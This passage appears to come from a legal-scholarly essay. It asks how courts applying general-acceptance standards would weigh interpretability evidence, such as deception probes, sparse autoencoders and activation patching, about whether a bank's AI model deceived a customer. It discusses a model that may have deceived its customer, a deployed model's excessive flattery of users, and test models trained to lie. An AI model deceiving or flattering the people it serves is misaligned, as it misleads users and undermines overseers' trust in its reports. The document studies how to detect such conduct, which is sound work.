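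The judges thought that acceptance among forensic DNA scientists might be "too narrow". The program also belonged to computer science, and computer scientists would ask whether the code did what the published method required. The judges ordered the company to give the defence access under a protective order, and left the trial judge to decide on general acceptance afterwards. A code review of an earlier program used in New York had found a function that dropped some data without notifying users, and this influenced the judges. Prosecutors replied that testing, rather than reading code, had first revealed the errors in another program, STRmix. The developers of STRmix (2021) also complained that some briefs in the case had misdescribed it.

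One of the court's reasons also applies to interpretability. A blood test can show how far off a breathalyser reading is, but TrueAllele's ratio has no true value to compare it with. Similarly, no one has an independent record of whether the bank's model was deceiving its customer. When an answer is hard to check, it makes sense to consult people who can check the steps that led to it. For the probe, they might include software engineers, who could find out whether the expert's code had read the activations at the right word.

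Adding communities makes evidence harder to admit, however, as two cases of suspected child abuse in the same state show. Prosecutors wanted a doctor to testify that shaking alone had caused the injuries. *State v. Darryl Nieves* (Pierre-Louis, 2025) held that biomechanical engineers were a relevant community as well as doctors, because the theory had started from experiments on whiplash. Prosecutors had shown acceptance by many doctors but not by the engineers, so the court kept the testimony out. Justice Wainer Apter, the only dissenter, complained that the majority had let individual engineers veto the view of every major medical society.

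For the bank, this could give statisticians, neuroscientists and several kinds of AI researcher a veto each. A veto would be too strict if a field were only loosely connected with the evidence. It is easier to justify when the field's members are judging a step essential to the expert's opinion, as the population geneticists were in *Porter*.

### Who could judge a probe or a patch

The closest precedent for the bank's expert may be *United States v. Semrau* (2012). A psychologist accused of health care fraud wanted Steven Laken to testify, whose company offered to detect lies with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. The prosecution called Marcus Raichle, a pioneer of brain imaging, and Peter Imrey, a statistician. Neither made a living from lie detection, but both had served on a National Academies committee that reviewed the polygraph. The trial court excluded Laken's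 evidence, partly because nobody knew the technique's error rate outside the laboratory and partly because scientists did not generally accept it for detecting lies in real life. A federal appeals court agreed.

Raichle and Imrey were the kind of people Eldridge had in mind in *Reed* because they could judge experiments that others had done. His rule would not count everyone who calls themselves a machine learning researcher, but several groups could judge parts of the bank's evidence.

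Machine learning researchers who work with language models could judge how the expert trained and tested the probe. They would ask whether near-copies of the training passages were in the test set, and whether a simple classifier that read only the words of the conversation would have done as well. They would also ask how closely the training passages resembled a conversation about bank fees. Researchers across the field have studied why classifiers often fail on unfamiliar data, so it seems too strict to reserve that last question for people who have built deception probes, as supporters of the practitioners would.

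Statisticians could estimate how much the expert's choices had inflated the result. Suppose the model has 40 layers, and the expert trains a probe at each one and reports whichever scores best on 50 test conversations, half of them deceptive. Even if every probe performed at chance, the best of 40 independent probes would score about 65%. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the actual inflation would be smaller, but a statistician would still insist on a fresh set of conversations for the final test.

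Activation patching is a causal experiment, so researchers in causal inference, who study how to draw causal conclusions from data, could judge it without having used it on a language model. For the bank's patch, a causal-inference researcher might ask for a control in which the expert replaces the correct fee schedule with an irrelevant one of the same length, perhaps for mortgages. If copying activations from that run also pushed the model towards "yes", the activations must have carried something other than the missing fact. The researcher could also ask for the reverse experiment, copying activations from the original run into the corrected one to see whether the right answer disappears. Patches at two different places might each close four fifths of the gap, so the expert should not describe the result as four fifths of the cause.

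Neuroscientists have used simple classifiers for years to work out from brain scans what a person is looking at. They know that information a researcher can read from a brain may play no part in what the person does, and the same is true of information a probe reads from a model. In 2006 the psychologist Russell Poldrack warned against "reverse inference", which means inferring a particular mental process from activity in a brain region that many other processes also activate. Someone applying his warning to a probe would ask what else raises or lowers its score. Neuroscientists would know much less about the model itself, so their views on how it stores information should count for less.

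Some questions would still be left to the practitioners, such as whether an SAE trained on general text has missed the kind of latent that matters in a chat. The other groups could find a serious fault elsewhere without answering these questions.

### What the wider field thinks

In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the best-known survey of AI researchers. One question related to interpretability was whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only about 20% of respondents thought this more likely than not.

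The answer suggests that the wider field was not very confident about explaining AI decisions, but a court can learn little from it about the bank's probe. The question was about ordinary users and all sorts of choices. A researcher could expect users to remain unable to understand those choices and still believe that specialists with full access to a model could detect some kinds of deception. The survey did not cover probes, SAEs or patching. It is also three years old, which is a long time in this field, and only about 15% of the people invited took part.

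ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, the three leading machine learning conferences, have all published many interpretability papers. This shows that the wider field considers the work worth discussing, and publication gives outsiders a chance to object. But a few reviewers and a more senior researcher decide only whether each submission is sound, new and interesting enough to present, and a paper can meet that standard while describing a method that nobody should rely on in court. The organisers also try to send papers to reviewers who know the subject, so the reviewers of a paper on SAEs may well be SAE researchers.

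The *Pickett* case, in the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, shows the risk of merely counting publications. Of the 36 studies meant to validate TrueAllele, seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin had written six of those and advised on the other. The first court to admit the program, in Pennsylvania, had relied on two published studies without mentioning that Perlin was an author of both. Later courts cited that ruling, and the New Jersey judges called the result a "house of cards".

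An old dispute about attention provides evidence for both sides of the question, since conferences published the opposing papers and outsiders to the method did useful work. Attention weights are numbers a model computes that set how much it draws on each word of a text. By the late 2010s, researchers often displayed these weights as a heat map to explain why a model had, for example, classified a film review as negative. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). In the models they trained, the weights often didn't match other measures of which words mattered. They could also replace the weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction.

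Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They pointed out that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for one text at a time while leaving the rest of the model alone, which did not show that a model would ever learn such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter could train whole models to use different weights, but those weights were less useful than the originals as a guide for a simpler model. On some tasks, though, a model that gave every word equal weight did about as well as one with normal attention, so the weights could not have explained much there. They also argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what people mean by the term.

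The dispute never produced a clear winner. Researchers still look at attention weights, but the careful ones treat them as a clue to follow up with an experiment such as patching. If a court had asked in 2019 whether the field accepted attention as an explanation, it would have found two good papers with opposite titles, both from leading language-processing conferences. It would have had to conclude, correctly, that the question was still open. Jain and Wallace did not invent attention, but they found the problem with measures that any competent researcher in the field could have computed. Others did much the same when they tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model.

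### Researchers who have never used the methods

Most machine learning researchers have never trained an SAE or patched an activation, so a supporter of the practitioners could fairly ask why those researchers' views should count. In a later murder case, New Jersey prosecutors similarly objected that most of the defence's experts had never tried STRmix. After a hearing, the court refused to exclude the STRmix results (Lemieux, 2025), so a challenge from software experts does not always keep a program out of court.

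The complaint conflates two groups. Some people have never used a method but have read the experiments and judged them inadequate, like the six acoustics researchers. Others have never looked at it and have no opinion. Under the rule in *Reed*, only the first group counts. Eldridge could therefore treat the Nalline case as an exception for unusual circumstances. Most doctors in that case didn't know the test, whereas 42 speech scientists had voted against voiceprints.

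A survey that asked every machine learning researcher whether they accepted deception probes would mix those who had studied the evidence with those who had no view. If 90% had no view, it would be equally misleading to report that only a few per cent accepted the probes or that hardly anyone objected. The useful figure would be the split among those who had studied the evidence.

Scientists' unfamiliarity with a new technique still hurts the bank, because the side offering the technique has to show that scientists accept it. Kaplan wrote that the early voiceprint rulings reflected "an absence of study" rather than a consensus. A court that found the same about deception probes would have to exclude the evidence under *Frye*, even if nobody objected to it.

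The remedy is to get more people to study the method, as the Acoustical Society did when it asked six scientists for a report. Researchers who know language models and statistics could probably form a useful opinion of a probe in weeks, if they had its weights, its training passages and the model's activations. The activations may be the hardest to get, because outsiders usually can't read them in a company's private model. A court could compel access under a protective order like the one the judges required in *Pickett*.

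Waiting for the wider field to accept a method can disadvantage a company's opponent instead of the company. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, point out that a general-acceptance requirement can keep out evidence against an algorithm, as well as evidence that relies on one, while experts are still arguing about how to assess algorithms. They describe a murder case in which prosecutors withdrew evidence from ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunshots by microphone, apparently to avoid a ruling against it. In the bank's case, the customer might be the one offering a probe's high score for deception as evidence. A court that insisted on broad acceptance would have to exclude that score too, and the customer would probably find it harder than the bank to pay for studies that could persuade the court.

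## The case for skeptics and disinterested assessors

Machine learning researchers who have never trained a probe may still want probes to work. They may own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one, and companies find it easier to sell models that someone can check from the inside. Some courts and scholars therefore ask what people stand to lose, rather than which field they belong to. On this view, acceptance means little until it includes disinterested people, whose livelihood, reputation and career don't depend on the method.

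### The Michigan rule

The rule took shape in the Michigan Supreme Court's *People v. Barbara* (1977). A jury had convicted Joseph Barbara of extortion, and he wanted a new trial partly because he and a new witness had passed polygraph tests. To show that the tests worked, his side relied on testimony from six experts. The defence lawyer F. Lee Bailey had assembled most of that testimony for another case. Polygraphy was a principal occupation for all six experts. Lynn Marcy had given more than 9,000 tests and guessed that he could check 30% of them against later events, which had confirmed more than 95% of those results. John Reid had given about 35,000 tests and knew of only six guilty people he had cleared.

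These figures include only the mistakes that came to light. Another of the six testified that many states commonly did not prosecute people who passed, so in those cases nobody would have found out whether they were guilty.

The court wanted to hear from "disinterested scientists whose livelihood was not intimately connected" with the polygraph. The testimony showed that polygraphers trusted the device, but not that scientists did, so the court kept the results out of trials. It did let judges consider them when deciding whether to grant a new trial, a decision with looser rules of evidence. A safety reviewer could treat a deception probe the same way, ordering more tests when its score is high but not clearing a model because its score is low.

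Nine years later, in *People v. Young* (1986), the Michigan Supreme Court applied the rule to electrophoresis of dried blood, a protein test that few scientists outside police laboratories had used. A detective had used it to compare blood from a murder scene with the defendant's. Minnesota's judges later accepted the test on the word of its users. In *Young*, only two of the scientists who testified about the method had substantial experience with crime-scene blood, and neither was neutral. Benjamin Grunbaum, who testified for the defence, had led the project that produced the test, then quit and accused his former colleagues of misrepresenting the results. An independent group found no grounds for the accusation. George Sensabaugh, who testified for the prosecution, had worked with the test's developer, Brian Wraxall, and had been a paid consultant to a crime laboratory.

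Levin, who wrote the opinion, conceded that "a certain degree of 'interest' must be tolerated", since otherwise nobody who knew the technique could testify. But he excluded people whose livelihood was intimately connected with it. That ruled out the detective, who had helped to develop the test, and the head of the FBI's blood laboratory, but not Grunbaum or Sensabaugh. In a footnote that Cole quotes, Levin explained that people who depend on a technique would "in effect self-certify" it. The legal scholar Bert Black calls this self-validation, meaning that a group certifies its own method by declaring that it accepts it.

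Two scientists were too few to show a consensus, so Levin added geneticists who used electrophoresis in their own research, who were more disinterested but knew less. One of them, Rachael Fisher, said of the version the police used, "I have no reason to suppose it wouldn't work." Levin replied that this might be enough if the defence had to prove the test unreliable, but the prosecution had to prove it reliable. Nobody independent of Wraxall had published a study of his version, and nobody had measured how soil or gasoline affected the results. The court ordered a new trial.

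Boyle dissented, calling the rule a "Catch 22" that treated the people who knew most about the test as the least persuasive witnesses. He said it would have devalued the opinions of Jonas Salk, Albert Einstein and Marie Curie about their own work. Levin had dismissed the blind trials of the test as Wraxall checking his own work. Boyle replied that analysts at four laboratories had typed the bloodstains without knowing which markers they contained, and that only one of their 912 readings was wrong. That result is better evidence than Fisher's lack of doubts, although it does not answer Levin's question about soil and gasoline.

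Michigan changed its general rule in 2004, when it adopted the *Daubert* standard, according to the Michigan Courts' *Expert Witnesses and Scientific Evidence*. But a statute, the Michigan Legislature's *MCL 600 2955* (1995), still has the older wording and requires a novel method to have general acceptance "among impartial and disinterested experts in the field".

The Alaska Supreme Court excluded some people from the relevant scientific community for a different reason in *Contreras v. State* (1986), where a police officer had hypnotized two crime victims to help them identify their attackers. The court counted academics, scientists and health professionals who had studied or used hypnosis. It did not count anyone who was merely a "practitioner, technician or 'operator'", such as the officer, because *Frye* calls for scientific judgments rather than technical ones.

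Alaska's rule concerns training rather than money, since a psychiatrist who made a living from hypnotizing patients would still have counted. It would not disqualify interpretability researchers, but it might disqualify an auditor who ran someone else's probe and could only report the score. The judges also gave skeptics considerable power. Following a California decision, they thought a court could safely find no consensus if the scientists who publicly opposed a technique were "significant either in number or expertise".

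### Cole's meta-experts

Michigan's judges could turn to geneticists, but Cole asks what a court should do when no neighbouring science exists, as with fingerprints. Fingerprint examiners accepted their own method, but most had no scientific training, and no established discipline was responsible for checking them.

Cole compares the problem with judging astrology. Astronomers spend very little time judging astrologers, though they may seem the right people to do it. A mixture of psychologists, statisticians and astronomers have chosen to test astrologers' claims. Cole calls such people meta-experts, because they evaluate other experts' claims without practising their methods, and argues that a *Frye* court has little choice but to ask them. When Cole consulted the meta-experts on fingerprints, they did not generally accept the examiners' claims, although courts had almost always admitted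 the evidence.

This approach is weakened by the fact that meta-experts choose themselves. A scientist who assumes that fingerprint matching works has little reason to spend years studying it, so the people who do study it may have started out with doubts. Cole, who studies it, discloses having consulted for the defendant in a case that the article discusses. This shows that an outsider is not automatically disinterested, though it does not make the argument wrong.

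The bank's case needs meta-experts for only part of the evidence. Machine learning researchers can check how the expert trained the probe, but there is no established science for checking whether a low score means the model was honest. For that, a court might assemble a statistician, a psychologist who studies lying and a researcher who trains models to deceive. A legal treatise that Cole quotes suggests looking for critics of handwriting analysis among the few academics who have tested it or studied the literature, and among analysts "who have developed second thoughts", and interpretability has critics of all these kinds.

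### New York's DNA software

New York's highest court has considered how much outside checking a method needs when its developers have tested it and an official committee has approved it. One case, *People v. Williams* (2020), is unrelated to the Californian case of the same name about Nalline. It concerned a program that New York City's medical examiner's office had written to interpret mixtures of DNA and had not shared with anyone. "The sole developer and the sole user are the same," Fahey wrote for the court, and called this "an invitation to bias".

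A state committee of DNA scientists had approved the program, but some of the reviewers worked for the office that made it. Fahey dismissed their approval as an "insular endorsement" and wanted support from people "with no professional interest" in the program's acceptance. He therefore concluded that the trial judge should have held a hearing on whether scientists accepted it, but the court upheld the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming. Chief Judge DiFiore agreed about the hearing but defended the committee, a highly qualified body set up under state law to review such methods.

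The defence in *Williams* also challenged the office's technique for testing very small amounts of DNA, which copied the material through 31 cycles instead of the usual 28. One of the defence's best sources was an article by Bruce Budowle and colleagues, *Low Copy Number Typing Has Yet to Achieve "General Acceptance"*. Budowle held a senior post at a Texas university centre whose laboratory did the same kind of testing, but only to identify missing persons. He knew the technique well and did not need criminal courts to accept it, which makes him a better model of a useful skeptic than someone who had never worked with DNA.

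The New York Court of Appeals was easier on developers in *People v Wakefield* (2022), another murder case. It concerned TrueAllele, the program whose maker the New Jersey judges had ordered to show the defence its source code. Mark Perlin, the program's developer, had taken part in most of its roughly 25 validation studies, but laboratories had carried out four without him. In two of those, the New York State Police laboratory tested mixtures of DNA from as many as four known people. DiFiore, now writing for the majority, recalled an earlier judge's warning about "self-validation by a small group" but held that Perlin's involvement did not rule out general acceptance. The defence had called no expert at the hearing. Rivera agreed with the outcome only because the other evidence was overwhelming, and objected to relying on studies "by interested parties" while outsiders could not see the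 code.

Perlin's company sold TrueAllele, so he had more obvious reasons to want his program accepted than a city office did. The difference between the cases seems to be that other laboratories could run TrueAllele on samples with known answers, while nobody outside the medical examiner's office could run the city's program. A court that followed both decisions could admit a deception probe built by an AI company if outsiders had tested it on models known to deceive. It should be much more doubtful about a probe that only the company could run.

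### What the AI skeptics reject

Skeptics of interpretability object to different things, and a judge would need to know which objections apply to the bank's evidence.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubt the whole mechanistic programme. The forum post *SAE vs. RepE* quotes at length from their May 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They describe the returns from a decade of interpretability research as "roughly nonexistent". They suggest that a model's operations may not rest on a neat set of understandable concepts. They also observe that a model often behaves much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which implies that its components explain little on their own.

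Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, an approach Hendrycks helped to develop. It interprets patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to detect or change a model's behaviour. The bank's linear probe also reads a pattern across many neurons, so Hendrycks and Hiscott could reject the expert's conclusions from SAEs and still take the probe seriously. A judge would be wrong to count them simply as opponents of interpretability.

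Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to explaining an opaque model after the fact. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argued that an explanation can't match the original model completely, because nobody would then need the original, so some explanations must be wrong about some cases. Rudin prefers models that a person can follow from the start. One such model used a few rules about age, sex and past offences to predict whether someone would be arrested again, and did about as well as a secret commercial system that courts were using.

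A bank could follow some of this advice by having a short program look up and display the fee, but building a whole conversational assistant that a person could follow step by step is much harder. Rudin mostly addresses whether the bank should have used an opaque model at all, and that question comes too late to help a judge who has to decide what the model did. But her point about unfaithful explanations applies to the SAE, whose approximation might have been wrong in this conversation.

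The most relevant doubts come from Nanda, an insider. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), he argued that interpretability is worth having as one safeguard among several but will not give high confidence that an advanced model is honest. A researcher who finds no deception can't easily tell whether there was none or the tools missed it. The bank's expert has this problem, since the whole opinion depends on a low score and an inactive latent.

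### Potts's replies

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford who works on interpretability, answers the most common objections to the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). The first is that neural networks are too complex for anyone to explain. Potts replies that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study without giving up. Potts allows that current approaches may not succeed, but is optimistic that researchers will find ones that do. That optimism is a reason to fund the research, but it doesn't help a judge, who has to rule on the methods that exist now. The reply also doesn't address Rudin's view that people can often avoid the problem by building simpler models.

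Other skeptics regard AI as a branch of engineering that can progress without theory. Potts compares them to structural engineers who say they don't need models of wind shear. Some define interpretability only as analysis, which Potts considers too narrow because the best techniques can also improve a model.

Potts then gives his most direct answer to Hendrycks and Hiscott, which is a set of examples of such improvements. In 2013, two researchers developed a way to trace an image classifier's decisions and used it to find a better classifier. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in its input, led to better designs for another kind of model. Such examples are evidence that an explanation is right, because a mistaken one would be less likely to produce an improvement. But Potts also counts informal studies of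 how networks behave, while Hendrycks and Hiscott were criticizing a narrower programme, so both sides could be partly right. And a finding that improves a model's design is little evidence of whether a deception probe can be trusted in a bank conversation.

A related objection relies on the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" argument that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Potts answers that interpretability does not have to put human knowledge into a model. For instance, researchers who studied how models track word order found designs that work with much longer texts.

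Potts concedes most on safety, which is what matters to the bank. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no one traced the problem to particular activations or weights. Potts would have liked to cite interpretability here but admits, "I still don't have a success story to point to".

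Potts then imagines having to assess a model's risk with his "livelihood and reputation" at stake. In the near term, he would rely on large teams of people and AI systems that try to provoke bad behaviour. He would use interpretability to support those teams and invest in it for the long term. The Michigan judges distrusted witnesses whose livelihood depended on a method's acceptance, but the livelihood Potts imagines depends on being right. That stake would make an assessor more reliable, and a court has no reason to exclude assessors who have it.

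### Who is disinterested in AI

Few people who know enough to judge a deception probe would satisfy the Michigan rule. *Novel Scientific or Medical Evidence* (2004), an article in the *Michigan Bar Journal*, reports that courts applying the rule had rejected a government employee who used the procedure full-time and a board member of an organization that strongly promoted it. A court equally strict about AI would exclude the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and probably the staff of companies that sell interpretability tools.

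Company researchers have one good reason to be careful, since their employer could suffer if it trusted a faulty probe. But the employer also benefits when the public believes the probe works. These interests conflict if the probe has cleared a model the company has already released.

University researchers seem safer assessors because their salaries don't depend on probes, but some take grants from AI companies or rely on them for access to models, and their students may want jobs there. Potts wrote the reply to skeptics as a discussion paper for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic had organized. This does not discredit the paper, but its concession about safety should carry more weight than its defence of the field, because the concession was not what the hosts would have most liked to hear.

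That leaves outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Suppose a company claims its new model poses a low risk of catastrophic harm, and an evaluator reviews the claim and agrees. The evaluator might think the model is not yet capable of such harm, or it might trust the company's evidence that the model is honest. A court would need to know which, because an evaluator that relied on the model's limited abilities has not endorsed any method of reading the model's internals.

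An assessor can measure the limits of a model's abilities by giving it hard tasks, without claiming to read its intentions. Potts recommended a similar approach. A favourable review based on such tests would be little evidence that outsiders accept interpretability as proof of honesty.

Outside evaluators also need access to material the company hasn't published. If the company left its most worrying examples out of its public report, a disinterested reader who saw only that report would judge the company too favourably. But the company decides who sees the unpublished material, and an evaluator that needs its cooperation next year has some reason not to offend it.

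### What relative disinterest would require

Practitioners can fairly object that their critics have professional stakes too. Grunbaum may have wanted to prove that he was right to quit the blood project. Hendrycks's line of research could gain money and attention if funders gave up on SAEs, and Rudin has built her career on the interpretable models she recommends. A court that excludes practitioners because of their stakes and then listens only to their rivals would still be relying on biased testimony.

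A rival's acceptance of a method is more informative than a rival's rejection, while the reverse is true for a practitioner. Suppose a rival would reject 95% of unsound methods and 90% of sound ones. If a judge starts by giving a method a 50% chance of being sound, the rival's rejection lowers that only to about 49%, while the rival's acceptance would raise it to about 67%. Hendrycks's rejection of SAEs should therefore count for little as a vote. His arguments should be judged separately, because anyone can test them by removing a layer from a model and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Nanda's doubts count for more as a vote, since his field depends on people's confidence in it. However, his team had recently changed its research direction, which gave him some reason to lower expectations of the older work.

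Complete disinterest is too much to ask, as Levin recognized, but a court could reasonably ask for assessors who earn nothing from the probe or a competing method, and who disclose their grants, shares and past disputes. Assessors are not independent if the company can block publication or end their access after an unwelcome result, even if they have never taken its money. They should agree to publish whether the probe passes or fails, because critics and supporters may otherwise report only the results that suit them.

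Such assessors would still need help from practitioners. Without it, they might, like Fisher, lack any reason to doubt a test or any good reason to trust it. The bank's expert could explain how the probe works and warn them about known pitfalls. The assessors would then choose a set of models, some of them trained to lie about bank fees, and ask the expert to score their conversations without saying which models those were. The blind trials of the police blood test were similar, but the four laboratories sent their readings back to a company that had Wraxall under contract. In the bank's case, the assessors should keep the answers and count the errors themselves.

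## Interpretability illusions and whether insiders catch their own errors

Assessors who test the bank's probe will need practitioners to tell them how such methods go wrong, and practitioners can only report the mistakes they know about. A court can give more weight to practitioners' acceptance of a method if the people who build and use it usually find its faults soon. If only outsiders find the faults, the court needs to hear from them too.

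Past errors give some evidence about whether insiders catch their own mistakes. An interpretability illusion is a result that looks like an explanation of a model but comes from the method or the data. Researchers exposed three well-known ones between 2018 and 2023. The first affected pictures meant to explain image classifiers, the second the labels people give to neurons, and the third a refined form of activation patching.

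### Saliency maps of untrained networks

The simplest saliency map of a photograph shows, for each pixel, how much a classifier's score for a label such as "bird" would change if that pixel changed slightly. These gradient maps tend to look noisy, and researchers have invented many variations on them. Guided backpropagation, a variation from 2014, works backwards through the network as the gradient method does, but replaces negative values with zero on the way.

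Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, working back from the output layer until every weight was random. After each step, they compared the new maps with the originals. A network with random weights can't recognize a bird, so a map that explains how the trained network recognizes one should change. The gradient maps did change, but the maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

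In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorize the shuffled labels. The networks reproduced more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had learned what a zero looks like.

The likely reason is that guided backpropagation mostly traces the edges in the picture. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, produces very similar images without using a model. Someone who sees a neatly outlined bird may mistake the outline for an explanation, because a person would have looked at the bird.

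Integrated gradients, a newer method, produced maps that still looked like the original bird after several rounds of randomization. But once the researchers took into account whether the method had counted each pixel for or against the answer, the resemblance disappeared almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers.

Two of the method's developers, Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, had already responded to a shorter version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). In their reply, *A Note about* (2018), they randomized a network and printed the sum of the raw scores under each map. This sum approximates the difference between the model's score for the image and its score for an all-black image, which the map itself may not show. Adebayo and colleagues conceded in their full paper that their way of scaling the maps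 ignored this property, but added that people usually couldn't see this property by looking at a map.

The randomization test has its own weakness. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result depends on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. The 2018 tests therefore support the conclusion that a convincing picture is not evidence that a method works, but not the stronger conclusion that guided backpropagation is useless.

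Most of the 2018 team worked at Google Brain, then Google's AI research group. They had not invented guided backpropagation, but they were not outsiders, since one of them, Been Kim, had co-written SmoothGrad, a related method that they also tested. Their work came nearly four years after guided backpropagation appeared, and others had noticed part of the problem sooner. In 2016, Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi showed that some of these maps hardly depended on which neuron they were supposed to explain. People kept using the method anyway, and by 2018 one team had made it a step in finding shadows in ultrasound scans.

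### A neuron with several meanings

Researchers often label a neuron the same way they label an SAE's latents, by looking for a common theme in the texts that activate it most. The label "deception" in the bank's case probably came about this way.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, the ones that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others, so the neuron seemed to represent song titles. On Wikipedia, the same neuron responded most to sentences about historical events, many of which began with a date. In a collection of novels, the sentences that activated it most described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

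To see how common this was, the team ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the set was a top ten or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for individual neurons, compared with 14% of the random draws. This doesn't show that neurons have meanings, because the top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons in the layer, had patterns 82% of the time. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

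The main cause was the way BERT arranges sentences. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space, where similar sentences lie close together. The top ten sentences in any direction tend to be neighbours at one edge of the region, and therefore alike. In another collection, the same direction leads to a different edge and different sentences. The annotators were also part of the problem. One found patterns in 27 of 30 sets, another in only 23 of 40, and a third reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

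Some patterns held across all four collections. The team divided the sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, and checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. About 2% of the word-neuron pairs they checked showed such a trend in every collection, far more than chance would produce. Some directions in BERT therefore seem to have a stable meaning, but ten sentences from one source are not enough to identify them.

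In this case, users of the method caught the error in their own experiment. Their pilot study on one collection had given clear, publishable meanings for many neurons, and they noticed the problem because they tried a second collection. The paper came out two and a half years after BERT, although researchers had been interpreting neurons in image networks in a similar way since at least 2014. The customer's lawyer could request the same check by asking the bank's expert which texts the latent's label was based on and whether the label still fits in conversations with a bank.

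### Patching along a single direction

Ordinary activation patching copies all the activations at one place in the model. A finer version copies only their component along one direction, which researchers hope corresponds to a single concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that this version can appear to find a concept in a place where the model does not use it.

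The method works as follows. Let *v* be a direction of length one. The researcher measures how far the activations from each run extend along *v*, by computing *v·h* for the source run and for the base run. The patch then changes the base activations to

*h*(base) + [*v·h*(source) − *v·h*(base)] *v*

so that they match the source along *v* and stay the same in every other direction.

Suppose one part of a model has only two activations, *(a, d)*. The first, *a*, is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but nothing later in the model depends on it. The output equals the second, *d*, which is 0 on every real input, so the model never uses the concept.

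A researcher patches from the source (1, 0) into the base (−1, 0) along the direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2:

1. The source extends 1/√2 along *v*, and the base extends −1/√2.
2. The difference is 2/√2, or √2.
3. Multiplying *v* by √2 gives (1, 1).
4. Adding this to the base gives (0, 1), so the output moves from 0 to 1.

Because the patch changed the output in step with the concept, the researcher may conclude that *v* is where the model represents and uses the concept. But copying both activations in full would give (1, 0) and leave the output at 0. Patching along *a* alone would do the same, and patching along *d* alone would change nothing, because *d* is 0 in both runs. Patching along *v*, which mixes the two, changes the output because *a* differs between the runs and *d* can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call directions like *a* causally disconnected and those like *d* dormant.

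A researcher would be unlikely to choose such a mixture by hand. But a popular technique called distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find the direction that, when patched, best produces the intended change in output, whether or not the model normally uses that direction.

Makelov and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The model had to finish a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone. The right ending is "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model does this partly by tracking which name came first, and that one block of neurons contributes very little. Using DAS, the researchers nevertheless found a direction in that block that, when patched, removed 46.7% of the model's average preference for the right name. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers reduced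 the effect to 13.5%. Patching the whole block made the model slightly more confident in the right answer. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

They also tried DAS at the same layer on the model's main channel, which adds together all the results so far. The direction it found there passed the same checks. It reversed the preference on average, and removing the unread part or patching the whole channel hardly changed the effect. Makelov and colleagues therefore concluded that researchers can use DAS but need more evidence than a successful patch.

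The bank's expert copied all the activations at one place, so this illusion does not affect that patch. It would be a concern if the expert narrowed the patch to one direction and told the court that the model stored the fee in that direction.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Within two months, the developers of DAS rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They included Potts, who later wrote the replies to skeptics of interpretability. They argued that the critics had discovered a fact about how networks represent information, and that a good method should be able to find such facts.

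Wu and colleagues first argue that the critics' test also rejects correct explanations. Makelov and colleagues had illustrated interpretability illusions with a small network that turns an input *x* into three activations, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third activation carries the signal to the output, so (0, 0, 1) should count as a correct direction. But the part of that direction that affects the output is only (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patched from an input of 5 into an input of 1 using that part alone, the output rose to 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction looked like an illusion by the critics' standard.

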